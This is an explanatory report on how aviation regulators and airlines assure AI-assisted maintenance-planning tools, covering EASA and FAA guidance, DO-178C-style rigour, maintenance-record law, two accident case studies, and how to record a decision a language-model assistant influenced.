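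None of this is law yet. The comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* had said to expect it in 2026, but Ryan's article describes it as a future step. The second proposal is likely to matter to maintenance planners and dispatchers, because the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the continuing-airworthiness and air-operations regulations among those the agency intends to amend, and name CAMOs and maintenance organisations among those affected.

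The agency's concept papers give assurers detailed technical guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It includes two maintenance examples, one on timing corrosion inspections according to how an aircraft has flown and the other on finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. EASA says that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, though applicants can use it to prepare for an approval. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards for good results) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic.

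These papers treat the three kinds of tool differently. Most fault predictors use machine learning, which Issue 02 covers. Waller's slides class search and optimisation methods as logic- and knowledge-based AI, so the new material in Issue 03 is more relevant to a scheduler that searches for the cheapest plan. EASA counts language models as hybrid AI, which Issue 02 does not cover. An airline that buys all three in one product therefore cannot assure it using Issue 02 alone.

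The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) deals mainly with aircraft and related systems for in-flight operations. It does not create duties for a planning office, but some of its principles are useful there. The FAA wants developers to use existing safety rules unless those rules prove inadequate, and to begin with lower-risk applications. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose model stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. It assigns responsibility for a system, including any bad results, to the designer and not to the AI.

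Later American work has not produced a standard for planning tools either. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two standards bodies, presented a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The report covers a project that ended in September 2024, so it contains little information about progress since then.

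### Ordinary software practice and the aviation standards

A good commercial software team tests its code and has a colleague review each change. It releases a new version to a few users first, so that it can withdraw a bad one early. Many teams also work to an error budget, which is the amount of failure they agree to allow over a set period. If a service may be unavailable 0.1% of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the team can keep releasing new features until those minutes are used up.

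An error budget suits a scheduler's availability, since planners can usually wait out 43 minutes of downtime, but it doesn't suit due dates. An error rate of 0.1% across 120,000 due dates would allow 120 wrong ones, any of which could be for a flight-control inspection. Staged release has a similar weakness because it relies on the first users noticing faults, and an aircraft with an overdue inspection normally flies like any other.

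Three standards published in 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards body, offer a stricter model. DO-178C covers software on aircraft, DO-278A covers ground systems for air traffic, and DO-330 covers the tools engineers use to build and check such software.

| | Ordinary practice | DO-178C | DO-278A | DO-330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What sets the rigour** | The team's judgement or the customer's contract | Severity of the failure: level A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect) | Safety assessment of the air traffic system: levels 1 to 6 | What the tool's errors could do, and the level of the software it serves: levels 1 to 5 |
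| **Requirements traceability** | Tickets link some changes to requests | Links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, with less detail at level D | Much the same, with extra provisions for off-the-shelf software | Links from users' needs to tests, and through the code at higher levels |
| **Independence** | A colleague reviews changes; authors often write their own tests | Someone other than the author must verify the work for 30 of 71 objectives at level A and 2 of 26 at level D | Rises with the level | Rises with the level |
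| **Structural coverage** | Optional, often a target percentage of lines | Every statement at level C; also every decision outcome at B; also every condition's separate effect at A | The same three steps, at levels 3, 2 and 1 | The same three steps, at levels 3, 2 and 1 |
| **Configuration control** | Version history for the code | Also covers requirements, tests and build settings, so that engineers can rebuild an approved version | Also covers data that adapts the system to a site | Also covers the tool's settings and operating environment |
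| **Problem reports** | The team ranks bugs and may leave some open indefinitely | Engineers record problems and justify any still open at approval | Much the same, judged by the effect on air traffic services | Engineers assess known faults for their effect on the tool's users |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a due-date checker marks a task as due if either the flight hours or the calendar days have reached their limit. One test with hours over the limit runs the statement that marks the task, which satisfies the level C requirement for that line. Level B adds a test in which neither limit has been reached, so that the tests cover both outcomes. The checker could still pass both tests if the programmer typed the wrong field name in the calendar condition. Level A also requires a test in which only the calendar limit has been reached,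 which exposes the mistake.

Commercial software teams measure test coverage too. Under DO-178C, engineers first write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code those tests never reached. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. The last two would be easy to overlook if programmers just wrote more tests until the coverage percentage looked good.

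None of the three standards legally applies to maintenance-planning software. The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as one way to meet the certification rules for airborne software. DO-278A serves a similar purpose for ground systems in air traffic control, and developers of either kind of software use DO-330 when they need to qualify a tool. An airline that applies these standards to a scheduler does so voluntarily and can use only the parts that suit it.

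DO-330 is probably the closest match. Under DO-178C, engineers must qualify a tool if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. This is close to EASA's test. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs less rigour than one that could introduce an error, but it may need more if engineers use it to justify dropping another check. By analogy, a due-date checker that could miss a late task needs less rigour than a scheduler that could introduce one. An airline that stopped planners' reviews because it had the checker should ask for stronger evidence about the checker.

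Assurance guidance has been borrowed between fields before. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case (a structured argument that links a main claim to evidence) for a computer model of UK airspace. The model's developers used EASA's AI guidance because it was detailed and likely to align with the rules the UK regulator is still developing.

In ordinary software practice, a team that runs thousands of automated tests after every change may find a new fault within minutes, and staged release helps with problems that users can see. An airline can keep both practices and add traced requirements, independent verification and controlled records for the functions that affect airworthiness.

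### Why tracing the code does not settle what a trained model does

In conventional code, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it. The requirement "Mark the task as due at 4,000 hours" becomes a comparison with the number 4,000, and a reviewer can see if somebody typed 40,000 instead.

A trained model has no line of code for "recognise a pump that is about to fail". Its code mostly multiplies sensor readings by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match past examples. The same code with different weights could predict tyre wear. A reviewer could trace every line of the code to a requirement and still not know whether the model will miss a failing pump.

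Structural coverage is little help. In many models, a single input runs nearly all of the code because the program does the same arithmetic for every input. Engineers could reach full statement coverage by testing with data from one healthy pump and still not know how the model handles failing pumps.

SAE International and EUROCAE make the same point in their draft standard, which says that a machine produces the low-level design and that people cannot trace that design directly to functional needs. The Military Aviation Authority likewise says that AI differs from traditional software mainly in its low-level requirements and how engineers verify them. The authority considers it infeasible to test an AI system in every foreseeable condition, as with other complex software, and says that such testing cannot replace development assurance.

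The problem only partly affects a scheduler. If the scheduler searches for the cheapest plan within fixed limits, engineers can trace each limit to the code that enforces it. They may not be able to explain why it chose Tuesday over Monday, but they can show that both nights were legal. If the scheduler also uses a trained model to estimate how long each job will take, that model needs different evidence.

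### Learning assurance, from the operational domain to the finished tool

EASA's approach is learning assurance, the planned activities that show a trained model and its data meet their requirements. The hydraulic-pump model can serve as an example throughout.

Developers first define the operational domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which they will show that the system works. For the pump model, this might be one aircraft type with one pump part number, flying for one to five hours in air temperatures from −30 to 45°C, with readings from working pressure and temperature sensors. If the airline buys older aircraft with a different pump, those aircraft are outside the domain. The tool should then report that it has no valid prediction, because planners might take a blank warning screen to mean that the pump is healthy.

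The domain has to be specific enough for developers to check that they have covered it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and looking at the data in each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of quantities, so ten quantities with five ranges each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. If each of Safran's 600,000 monitored flights counted as one data point, they could fill at most about 6% of the boxes.

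Many of those boxes will be impossible in practice, and some of the quantities may have no effect on the pump. Developers can combine or remove boxes, but they should give an engineering reason each time. They can also choose a narrower domain. An airline may get more from a model with good evidence for flights of one to three hours than from one that is claimed to work everywhere.

In the Halldale article, EASA said that training, validation and test data must accurately represent the conditions in which the system will operate. It also listed requirements for traceable sources, quality controls, labels where needed, and independence between the data sets. Each of these can go wrong in maintenance records. A record labelled "pump removed" doesn't show that the pump failed, since the workshop may have found nothing wrong with it. If an airline's mechanics always replaced pumps early, its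 records contain few examples of what happens just before a failure.

Training and test data may also not be independent if developers divide flights between them at random. For example, one aircraft's Monday flight could go into the training data and its Tuesday flight into the test data. If the model has learned the quirks of that aircraft's sensors, its test score will be higher than it would be on an unfamiliar aircraft. Putting all of an aircraft's flights in the same data set avoids this.

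During training, developers adjust the model and choose between versions using the validation data. A model that is too simple will miss real signs of wear, while one that is too flexible may memorise irrelevant details in the training records, such as which airport repaired a particular pump. EASA lists this trade-off among the challenges its guidance must address. The developers need to keep the exact data, settings and software version behind the chosen model so that it can be reproduced when a problem appears. They then freeze the model. EASA's proposed rules would allow a model to learn only offline and require each update to go through a controlled change process. The Military Aviation Authority also recommends fixed models for early applications.

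Verification tests the frozen model on data not used to build it. An overall accuracy score is not enough, because a model that never gives a warning would be 99.9% accurate if only one pump in 1,000 were about to fail. Developers should report missed failures and false alarms separately, and look at results in each part of the operational domain. They can also test robustness, for example by checking that small, realistic noise in the sensor readings does not reverse the prediction.

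Such tests can prove only a limited amount because failures are rare. Suppose the test data contain 60 pump failures and the model catches all of them. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The model would have to catch about 3,000 failures in a row to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000. Few airlines will ever have that many for a single part, which is another reason to keep the scheduled inspection or some other independent check.

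The last checks come after developers have built the model into the finished tool. The model received complete records in the right units in the laboratory, but in the airline's system the records for half the flights may arrive a day late, or a software update may change the unit used for pressure. Converting the model to run in the tool may also change how it rounds numbers, which can move a borderline case across the warning threshold. Developers can replay recorded flights through the whole system and compare its results with the laboratory's. They should include flights with missing data and check what the planner's screen shows. Monitoring continues in service because later changes to the fleet or the data can make this evidence invalid.

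These steps suit a predictor that an airline or its supplier has trained for one purpose, but they are much harder to apply to an assistant built on another company's general language model. The airline usually cannot inspect the training data, and "answer questions about maintenance" is too broad to serve as an operational domain. The airline can still specify which documents the assistant may search, test it with real technicians' questions and require staff to open the approved procedure. The evidence then covers that limited use, and most of the safety comes from the technician checking the answer against the procedure.

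### Does heavy assurance delay useful tools?

Developers and airlines can reasonably object that all this takes years and that the delay can cause harm. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing AI to market, and EASA agrees that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit. If a pump model would have prevented nine failures a year and the airline spends two years on its assurance, the model might have prevented 18 failures in that time. Planners also make mistakes with spreadsheets, so the existing process still carries risk if the airline rejects an imperfect scheduler.

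Matching the level of assurance to the risk addresses much of this. The airline can introduce the pump model quickly as an extra source of warnings and keep the scheduled inspections. It then gets most of the model's benefit early, while it gathers the evidence it would need to rely on the model for more. EASA says its framework would let low-risk applications advance faster, and AIN quotes the agency as supporting "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The FAA also wants to learn from lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones.

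The same approach works for a scheduler if the airline limits what the scheduler can affect. The airline might first use it only for cabin repairs and other tasks that cannot endanger the aircraft, while planners continue to schedule the critical inspections. Or the airline can build the due-date checker first and then use the scheduler for everything. The second option costs more at the start but reduces disputes about which tasks count as critical.

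Comparing the tool with the current process also helps. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that, where AI replaces an existing method and the old performance targets are still acceptable, it may be enough to show that the AI performs at least as well. An airline that wants to make this argument has to measure its planners' errors before it introduces the tool, and few will have done so. A good average would also not be enough if the tool made fewer small mistakes but missed critical inspections more often.

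The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI in maintenance must meet the same standards as any other aviation system. Taken literally, that would change little for an office scheduling tool, since ordinary planning software has no certificate either. If the association means the standards for equipment on the aircraft, its position would require level A or B work on tools that a simple independent check could make safe. EASA's approach seems better because it puts the effort where staff depend on the output.

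A practical weakness of this approach is that EASA has not yet published detailed criteria for deciding which tools need qualification, and an airline under time pressure has an incentive to describe a quick look at the screen as full, independent verification. An auditor can test that claim in a trial by removing one inspection from a draft plan and seeing whether anyone notices.

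## What must be recorded, and how far tolerance is zero

An auditor can test how well planners catch an omission today by removing an inspection from a draft plan. But the auditor has to rely on records made at the time to find out what the planners decided last March. Those records do not always contain the answer, even though people often describe aviation as having zero tolerance for undocumented decisions.

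For the invented airliner's week, American and European law requires a record of the finished inspection, the deferral of the air-conditioning pack and the release of Thursday's flight, but almost no record of why the planner chose Tuesday night for the inspection.

### Which rules apply to an airline

Any airline with a continuous airworthiness maintenance programme must record maintenance under the airline rules in part 121 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). It is easy to cite section 43.9 by mistake, since it governs what a mechanic must enter after working on an aircraft. The current text, in the government's online edition of the code (eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*), requires a description of the work, the completion date, and the signature and certificate number of the person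 who approves it. But paragraph (b) refers these airlines to part 121.

Section 91.417 (eCFR, *Maintenance records*) lists the records an aircraft's owner or operator must keep. It does not cover these airlines either, because the *Applicability* section of the Code of Federal Regulations exempts aircraft they maintain under such a programme.

Section 43.12 used to prohibit false maintenance entries, and older manuals and training courses may still cite it. The FAA removed it effective 3 November 2025 and put a broader prohibition in part 3. The airline's own duties are in the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* and *Records and Reports*.

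In Europe, Regulation 1321/2014 sets out the maintenance duties. Point M.A.305 covers each aircraft's records, CAMO.A.220 covers the records of the continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO), 145.A.50 covers the release to service, and 145.A.55 covers the maintenance organisation's records. Flight records fall under point ORO.MLR.115 of a separate regulation on air operations.

| Rule | What goes on record | Who records it, and when | Minimum time kept |
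|---|---|---|---|
| **US: 43.9** (not these airlines) | Work done, completion date, approver's signature and certificate | Whoever does the work | See 91.417 |
| **US: 91.417** (not these airlines) | Work and inspections; flight hours, life-limited parts and other status | Owner or operator | Work: until repeated or superseded, or one year. Status: passes to the buyer with the aircraft |
| **US: 121.380** | Proof that the release was justified; flight hours, time since inspections and other status | Airline | As for 91.417, but the last complete overhaul until equivalent work supersedes it |
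| **US: 121.709** | Airworthiness release or log entry | Authorised mechanic or repairman, before the aircraft flies again | Two months for a release form |
| **US: 121.701** | Action taken on a failure critical to flight safety | Whoever takes the action | None stated; copies stay in the aircraft |
| **US: 121.687 and 121.695** | Dispatch release, load manifest and flight plan | Airline prepares them; captain and dispatcher sign the release before departure | Three months |
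| **EU: M.A.305** | Releases, aircraft status, deferred tasks and defects, supporting work records | Owner or operator, through the CAMO at an airline; release entered within 30 days | Technical log: 36 months. Scheduled work: until superseded, and at least 36 months |
| **EU: CAMO.A.220** | Details of the CAMO's work; its safety-management processes | CAMO | Work: three years after it hands over the aircraft. Management system: five years |
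| **EU: 145.A.50** | Release to service, including any ordered work left undone | Certifying staff, before flight | See 145.A.55 |
| **EU: 145.A.55** | Details of maintenance done | Maintenance organisation | Three years |
| **EU: ORO.MLR.115** | Operational flight plan, mass and balance documents, journey log | Airline | Three months |

### The inspection, the deferral and the release

Under the American rule, the signature on Tuesday night certifies that the mechanics followed the airline's manual, an authorised person carried out every required inspection, no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy, and, as far as this work is concerned, the aircraft is in condition for safe operation. The airline may state in its manual that a signature stands for all four, so the entry can be very short. The European release works in a similar way. If the organisation could not finish everything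 the CAMO ordered, it may still release the aircraft within approved limits, but it must first enter that fact in the release.

A checking program that recalculates due dates needs the signed work records, so it matters how long the airline keeps them. If an inspection is due every 4,000 flight hours and the aircraft flies ten hours a day, the next inspection comes after 400 days. On an ordinary reading of section 121.380, the airline could discard the detailed record after a year, 35 days before it has to repeat the work. It would still have to keep the time since the last inspection, but the program is supposed to verify that figure. The European rule avoids the problem by requiring the airline to keep the record until newer work supersedes it. An American airline that wants such a check should keep its detailed records longer than the law requires.

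In an opinion proposing changes to the European rules, EASA linked incomplete technical records with wrong assessments of whether aircraft were airworthy. It also cited British accident investigators, who had recommended that owners keep overhaul records until the aircraft or part was destroyed or permanently out of service. The UK kept the European rules when it left the EU, and now goes slightly further than that recommendation for some records. UK CAA's *M.A.305 Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system* requires the latest releases and detailed records to be kept for at least 12 months after an aircraft is permanently withdrawn.

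The deferral of the pack must also be recorded. American MEL rules require records of inoperative equipment to be available to the pilot, and under M.A.305 deferred defects are part of the aircraft's current status. The entry shows which item is out of use and when the repair is due, and the planning tool uses it as input. If the mechanic tells the crew about the pack but enters nothing, the repair will be missing from the data used for scheduling.

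In the United States, eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* prohibits starting a domestic flight unless a dispatcher specifically authorises it. The only exception is when an aircraft stops for up to an hour at an intermediate airport named in the original release. The release must identify the aircraft and trip, list the airports, and give the type of operation and the minimum fuel. It must also include or have attached the latest weather reports or forecasts available at signing. The load manifest must show the aircraft's weight and the lowest of four weight limits, which depend on the runway, the route, the landing weight and the landing distance. These rules do not require the dispatcher to record which other routes the software offered or why the chosen one seemed better.

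American law does require an account of events in one case. If the captain and the airline talk by radio while the aircraft is under way, the airline must record the time, the aircraft's approximate position and a narrative of the contact, and keep the record for at least 30 days.

### Why Tuesday?

The rules require no comparable narrative for Monday's planning. Section 121.369 requires an airline's record system to describe the work and identify who approved it, but not to give a reason for the date.

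European law gives an auditor a little more to rely on. CAMO.A.220 requires a CAMO to record all details of work carried out, and the UK CAA's *M.A.714 Record-keeping* imposes the same duty. Planning is a large part of a CAMO's work, so an auditor could reasonably expect to see the plan it issued and any later changes. The requirement probably doesn't cover every slot the planner considered and rejected.

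Safety-management records are the closest thing to a record of reasons. When an American airline introduces a scheduler, it must keep the results of its risk assessment for as long as the resulting safety controls remain relevant. A CAMO must keep records of its main safety-management processes for five years. An airline should therefore be able to show why it judged the scheduler acceptable, even if it cannot show why a planner accepted a particular choice the scheduler made.

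There is a sensible case for not requiring planners to record why they chose one date over another within the approved limit. If Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all fall within it, the choice between them normally has no effect on airworthiness. An airline with 120,000 due dates could produce an enormous file of reasons that nobody would read. The law is strict when a planner wants to exceed the limit.

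But some choices within the limits do affect safety, such as scheduling the same job on both engines in one night. The FAA restricts this for ETOPS flights, on which a twin-engine aircraft flies a long way from the nearest suitable airport. Under section 121.374, an airline may not work on two identical or very similar critical systems during the same visit if a mistake could make such a system fail. If it cannot avoid doing so, it must use a different technician for each system, or have a second qualified person directly supervise one technician who does both. In either case, a qualified person must then test the systems on the ground, and in flight if the airline's programme requires it.

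That exception makes the planner's reason legally important, because the airline must be able to defend its claim that it could not avoid the double job. A plan that shows only that two tasks fell on the same night would not support that claim. With an AI scheduler, a human may never have formed a reason, so the record of an AI-influenced decision needs more fields than these rules require.

### A job left open at a shift change

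Two accidents show that safety depends heavily on maintenance records, but that records alone are not enough. Continental Express Flight 2574, an Embraer 120 turboprop, broke up near Eagle Lake, Texas, on 11 September 1991, killing all 14 people aboard. The night before, mechanics had begun replacing the rubber de-icing boots on the leading (front) edges of the horizontal tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 1992 that 47 screws were missing from the top of the left leading edge. The edge came off in flight and the aircraft pitched violently nose-down.

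An evening-shift inspector had helped the mechanics by removing the screws along the top of both sides of the tail. The night shift replaced the right-hand boot and postponed the left-hand one. Those who finished the work and released the aircraft did not know the top left screws were already out. The tail was too high for anyone on the ground to see the empty holes.

The evening supervisor had not given the mechanics the job cards on which they should have recorded the unfinished work, and he did not brief the incoming supervisor. The inspector wrote on a handover form that he had helped remove the boots, but a night-shift inspector had already read the form.

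So somebody had documented part of the work, but too late and in too little detail. A job card listing the open screws would probably have prevented the accident if the night shift had received it, because it would have shown a specific task to complete before the aircraft was released. An accurate entry made on the form after the night-shift inspector had read it would mainly have helped the investigators. Paperwork also could not restore an inspector's independence after the inspector had joined in the work.

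The airline's procedures already required a proper handover. The NTSB attributed the accident to maintenance and inspection staff not following procedures, and found that the airline's management and the FAA had contributed by not ensuring that they did. One board member, John Lauber, dissented because he wanted the probable cause to include management's failure to build a culture in which people followed the rules. His view still holds, since staff could have neglected a new form in the same way.

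Under current rules in the eCFR, an airline's manual must include procedures to ensure that staff properly complete interrupted work before the aircraft is released. Nobody may perform a required inspection of their own work. A scheduler can make compliance harder without breaking any limit, by splitting a six-hour job across two shifts because the hangar is free.

### A door plug with no removal record

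In the second accident, which originated in a factory, a door plug blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

The NTSB found in its 2025 final report that four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upward were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's team could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's process required a removal record, which should have led to a documented reinstallation and an inspection. Investigators found no such record and could not establish who had opened the plug.

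The record of the rivet repair showed that the rivets needed work, but not that somebody had opened the plug to reach them. A removal record would probably have prevented the accident by prompting someone to check the bolts. However, a worker who didn't know how to close the plug could still have signed off on the work, or an inspector could have missed the empty holes.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for the removal process. Blaming whoever failed to fill in the form would have left the next worker just as likely to make the same mistake.

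The case also matters to airlines that never open a door plug, because Alaska Airlines received an aircraft whose records showed nothing wrong. A scheduler or predictor that reads maintenance history would have had no basis for flagging the plug, since unrecorded work leaves the same history as work that was never done.

### False entries and honest mistakes

The law treats a lie in a record very differently from a slip. The FAA's consolidated prohibition is now in eCFR's *General Requirements*, and it applies to any document that someone keeps, makes or uses to show compliance. Three examples from a planning office show how it works:

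- An engineer signs for an inspection that he or she knows nobody did. This is an intentionally false statement.
- A planner finds an overdue task and knowingly leaves it out of a compliance report. This is a knowing omission of a material fact, which the old section 43.12 did not expressly prohibit.
- A planner copies the wrong date from a work card without noticing. This is an incorrect statement, and the FAA may withdraw an approval if the error was material to it.

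The FAA may respond to the engineer's lie or the planner's concealment with a civil penalty or action against any certificate the person holds. For a mistake, the only kind of action listed is withdrawing the affected approval. Levanto tells maintenance staff in *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA’s New Rules on Falsification* that intentional falsification requires knowing the statement is false and intending to deceive.

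The FAA's final rule, *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), explains that the agency's stricter 2024 proposal would have prohibited incorrect statements regardless of what the person knew. The FAA could then have acted against any certificate the person held, even one unrelated to the error. Airlines, pilots and repair stations objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The FAA agreed to change the text so that it would not apply strict liability, meaning punishment regardless of intent.

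The final rule is still broader than the ones it replaced, because it also covers 34 parts of the regulations that had no falsification rule of their own, including part 5, on safety management. An airline employee who knowingly invents test results for a scheduler's risk assessment would now break an explicit rule against falsification.

In December 2025 the FAA published a correction because the rule had mistakenly deleted three whole sections instead of one paragraph from each. The correction did not cover section 43.12, which remains deleted.

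According to D.O.M. Magazine's *Beyond FAA Enforcement*, the FAA's standard response to a deliberately falsified maintenance record is to revoke all of the mechanic's certificates, including any pilot's licence. The mechanic must wait at least a year before reapplying, then retake the tests, and may also face criminal prosecution. In Europe, a national authority can revoke or suspend the licence of an engineer who falsifies a maintenance record or knowingly signs a release for work that nobody did.

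Regulators generally prefer to fix the cause of an honest error. Under the FAA's 2015 compliance programme, an inspector can use training or a better procedure to settle a breach that came from a simple mistake or a flawed procedure. The FAA reserves its enforcement powers mainly for reckless or intentional breaches and for people who are unwilling or unable to comply. It normally seeks no civil penalty for an inadvertent breach if the airline voluntarily reports it before the FAA finds out, stops it at once and puts a lasting remedy in place. Employees have separate reporting programmes, but these do not protect intentional falsification.

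The approach in European law is called just culture. Regulation 376/2014 protects people from punishment for acts, omissions and decisions that match their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. EASA's *ED Decision 2026/005/R* (2026) aligned its guidance for CAMOs and maintenance organisations with the regulation's reporting rules.

This leniency exists because a mechanic who expects to lose a licence over a forgotten entry has good reason to stay quiet about it, and the airline then can't check the aircraft. The danger is that a regulator accepts the same honest error again and again. In the door-plug case, the NTSB found that the FAA's ineffective oversight contributed to the accident because the agency had not ensured that Boeing corrected repeated failures in its parts-removal process.

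An airline case is even harder to reconcile with zero tolerance. In February 2020 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported on used aircraft that Southwest Airlines had bought from foreign carriers. The airline had flown them on more than 150,000 flights without full confirmation from their records that they met American standards. The FAA had let the airline keep flying them while it worked through the paperwork.

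Regulators sometimes seek penalties when record-keeping breaks down. On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the door plug's removal. The allegations went well beyond missing records. They included hundreds of quality-system breaches at the factories of Boeing and its supplier, and pressure on an employee to sign off an aircraft that the employee had judged non-compliant. The penalty was not final, and Boeing had 30 days to respond.

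### What "zero tolerance" could mean

None of the American or European record-keeping rules in the table contains the phrase "zero tolerance". The FAA does use it for passengers who threaten or assault crew. In 2021 it announced that it would stop handling such cases with warnings or counselling and go straight to legal enforcement. By that standard, the FAA doesn't have zero tolerance for missing records, because its compliance programme allows counselling. European just culture comes close to zero tolerance only for wilful violations and gross negligence.

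The phrase "zero tolerance" more accurately describes the duty to have a release. Section 121.709 allows no flight after maintenance without a release or log entry, and makes no exception for a forgotten signature. Suppose the mechanics do Tuesday's inspection correctly but the engineer forgets to sign, and a planner discovers this on Friday night. At six flights a day, the aircraft has made 18 flights in breach of the rule, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

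If the planner reports the gap on Friday night, the airline should keep the aircraft on the ground until an authorised person has established what the mechanics did and made a properly dated entry. If the airline then discloses the breach to the FAA, explains how the aircraft left without a signature and changes the procedure, it will probably avoid a fine. If the engineer instead signs the form that night and dates it Tuesday, the inspection is no less complete, but the engineer has falsified a record and could lose every certificate he or she holds.

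## Recording and reviewing a decision that AI has influenced

Suppose the engineer who deferred the failed air-conditioning pack on Thursday morning had used a language-model assistant, which read the aircraft's fault message, searched the MEL and proposed a deferral with a ten-day limit. The engineer accepted the proposal. The law would require the same record as if the engineer had searched alone. If the limit later turned out to be wrong, an investigator could not tell from that record whether the assistant had misread the message, used an old document, or given a correct answer that the engineer then changed.

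### A poor entry and a complete one

The engineer might write:

> Pack 1 inop. Deferred per MEL, cat C, 10 days. AI checked.

An "AI checked" entry could satisfy the record-keeping rules if it also had the MEL item number, a date and a signature. But a reader cannot tell from it what the assistant checked or who is answerable for the result. In its roadmap, the FAA avoids human-centred language about AI because such language blurs who is responsible.

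The table shows a fuller decision record for the pack, dated Thursday 12 March. The details are invented. The proposals come from the September paper, which describes EASA's approach in general terms, and none of them is binding.

| Field | Basis | Complete entry for the pack |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and configuration | Law: the aircraft and its current status. Good practice: the part numbers the tool used | Registration; pack controller, part number ending 01 |
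| Input data, with times | Proposed: controls on data quality. Good practice: the inputs to each decision | Fault message, 06:12; list of installed parts, exported 5 January |
| Model and software versions | Proposed: configuration control of AI systems. Good practice: the versions in each entry | Assistant release 4.2; model of 20 January; instruction text, version 17 |
| Manuals and maintenance programme | Law: a revision date in US airline manuals. Good practice: that date in the entry | MEL revision 41, 2 February; maintenance programme revision 18 |
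| Output | Good practice | "Pack 1 inoperative. Category C. Repair by 22 March", with the MEL passage |
| Stated uncertainty | Proposed: information for users on a system's limits. Good practice: a probability or a list of alternatives | Second candidate: pack 1 overheat protection lost |
| Constraints checked | Law: compliance with the MEL's conditions. Good practice: a line for each | Pack 2 tested, 06:35; altitude limit sent to dispatcher, 06:41 |
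| Person's action and reason | Law: the deferral, and a signature if the work needs a release. Good practice: the reason | Engineer accepted the proposal, 06:44: "agrees with fault message" |
| Later changes | Law in Europe: corrections that leave the original entry visible. Good practice: who made each change, when and why | None at signing |

Suppose the airline had issued revision 42 of its MEL on Monday 9 March, moving the pack from category C to category B, and nobody had loaded it into the assistant. The pack would need repair within three days, by Sunday 15 March, but the entry allows another week. Anyone who compares the complete entry with the airline's list of current manuals will see that the assistant used revision 41, whereas the poor entry doesn't show which revision it used. A simple program could check the complete entry against the list before the engineer signs.

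A wrongly identified part can leave a similar trace. Suppose instead that the MEL was current, but mechanics had replaced the pack controller on 17 February with a newer version, part number ending 02. On that version, the same fault code means the pack has lost its overheat protection, which falls under a different MEL item with different conditions. The assistant used a parts list from January, so it looked up the wrong meaning. An investigator can find the error by comparing the part number in the entry with the one in the signed work record. The uncertainty field would also show that the right answer was the assistant's second candidate.

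The record is complete in both cases, but the decision is still bad. The engineer's reason, "agrees with fault message", helps to show why, because it means the engineer checked the proposal against the same message the assistant had read.

The FAA expects to finish a change in 2027 that will give manufacturers more freedom to use their own formats for master minimum equipment lists. An airline that uses software to extract limits from these lists should retest that software when the format changes, even if the limits stay the same.

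### Logs, explanations and legal records

Software can fill in most of these fields from a log it writes as events happen. The log records the assistant's inputs and outputs. It can show that the engineer opened the MEL passage at 06:43, but not whether the engineer read it or whether the assistant's answer was right.

An explanation generated afterwards is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. If an investigator asks the assistant in May why it chose category C in March, the model generates new text from the question and whatever documents it can retrieve then. The answer may be convincing and may cite revision 42, which the assistant did not have in March.

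Some explanations are tied more closely to the original calculation. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a search assistant for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a small training aircraft, whose heatmaps show which parts of a page matched the words in the question. The heatmaps help a developer understand why a page ranked highly, but a page that matches the words well can still be the wrong one.

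People also need different explanations at different times. Issue 02 of EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* separates explanations for people operating the system from those for development and for use after operation. An engineer using the system needs the relevant MEL passage and any close alternatives, while an investigator needs the inputs and versions the system used.

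The legal maintenance record is the entry that a person signs and is answerable for, and the airline must keep it for the period set by law. A log can support the entry but cannot replace it. The airline should link the log to the entry and keep the log for at least as long, or the supporting evidence may be lost before the entry is.

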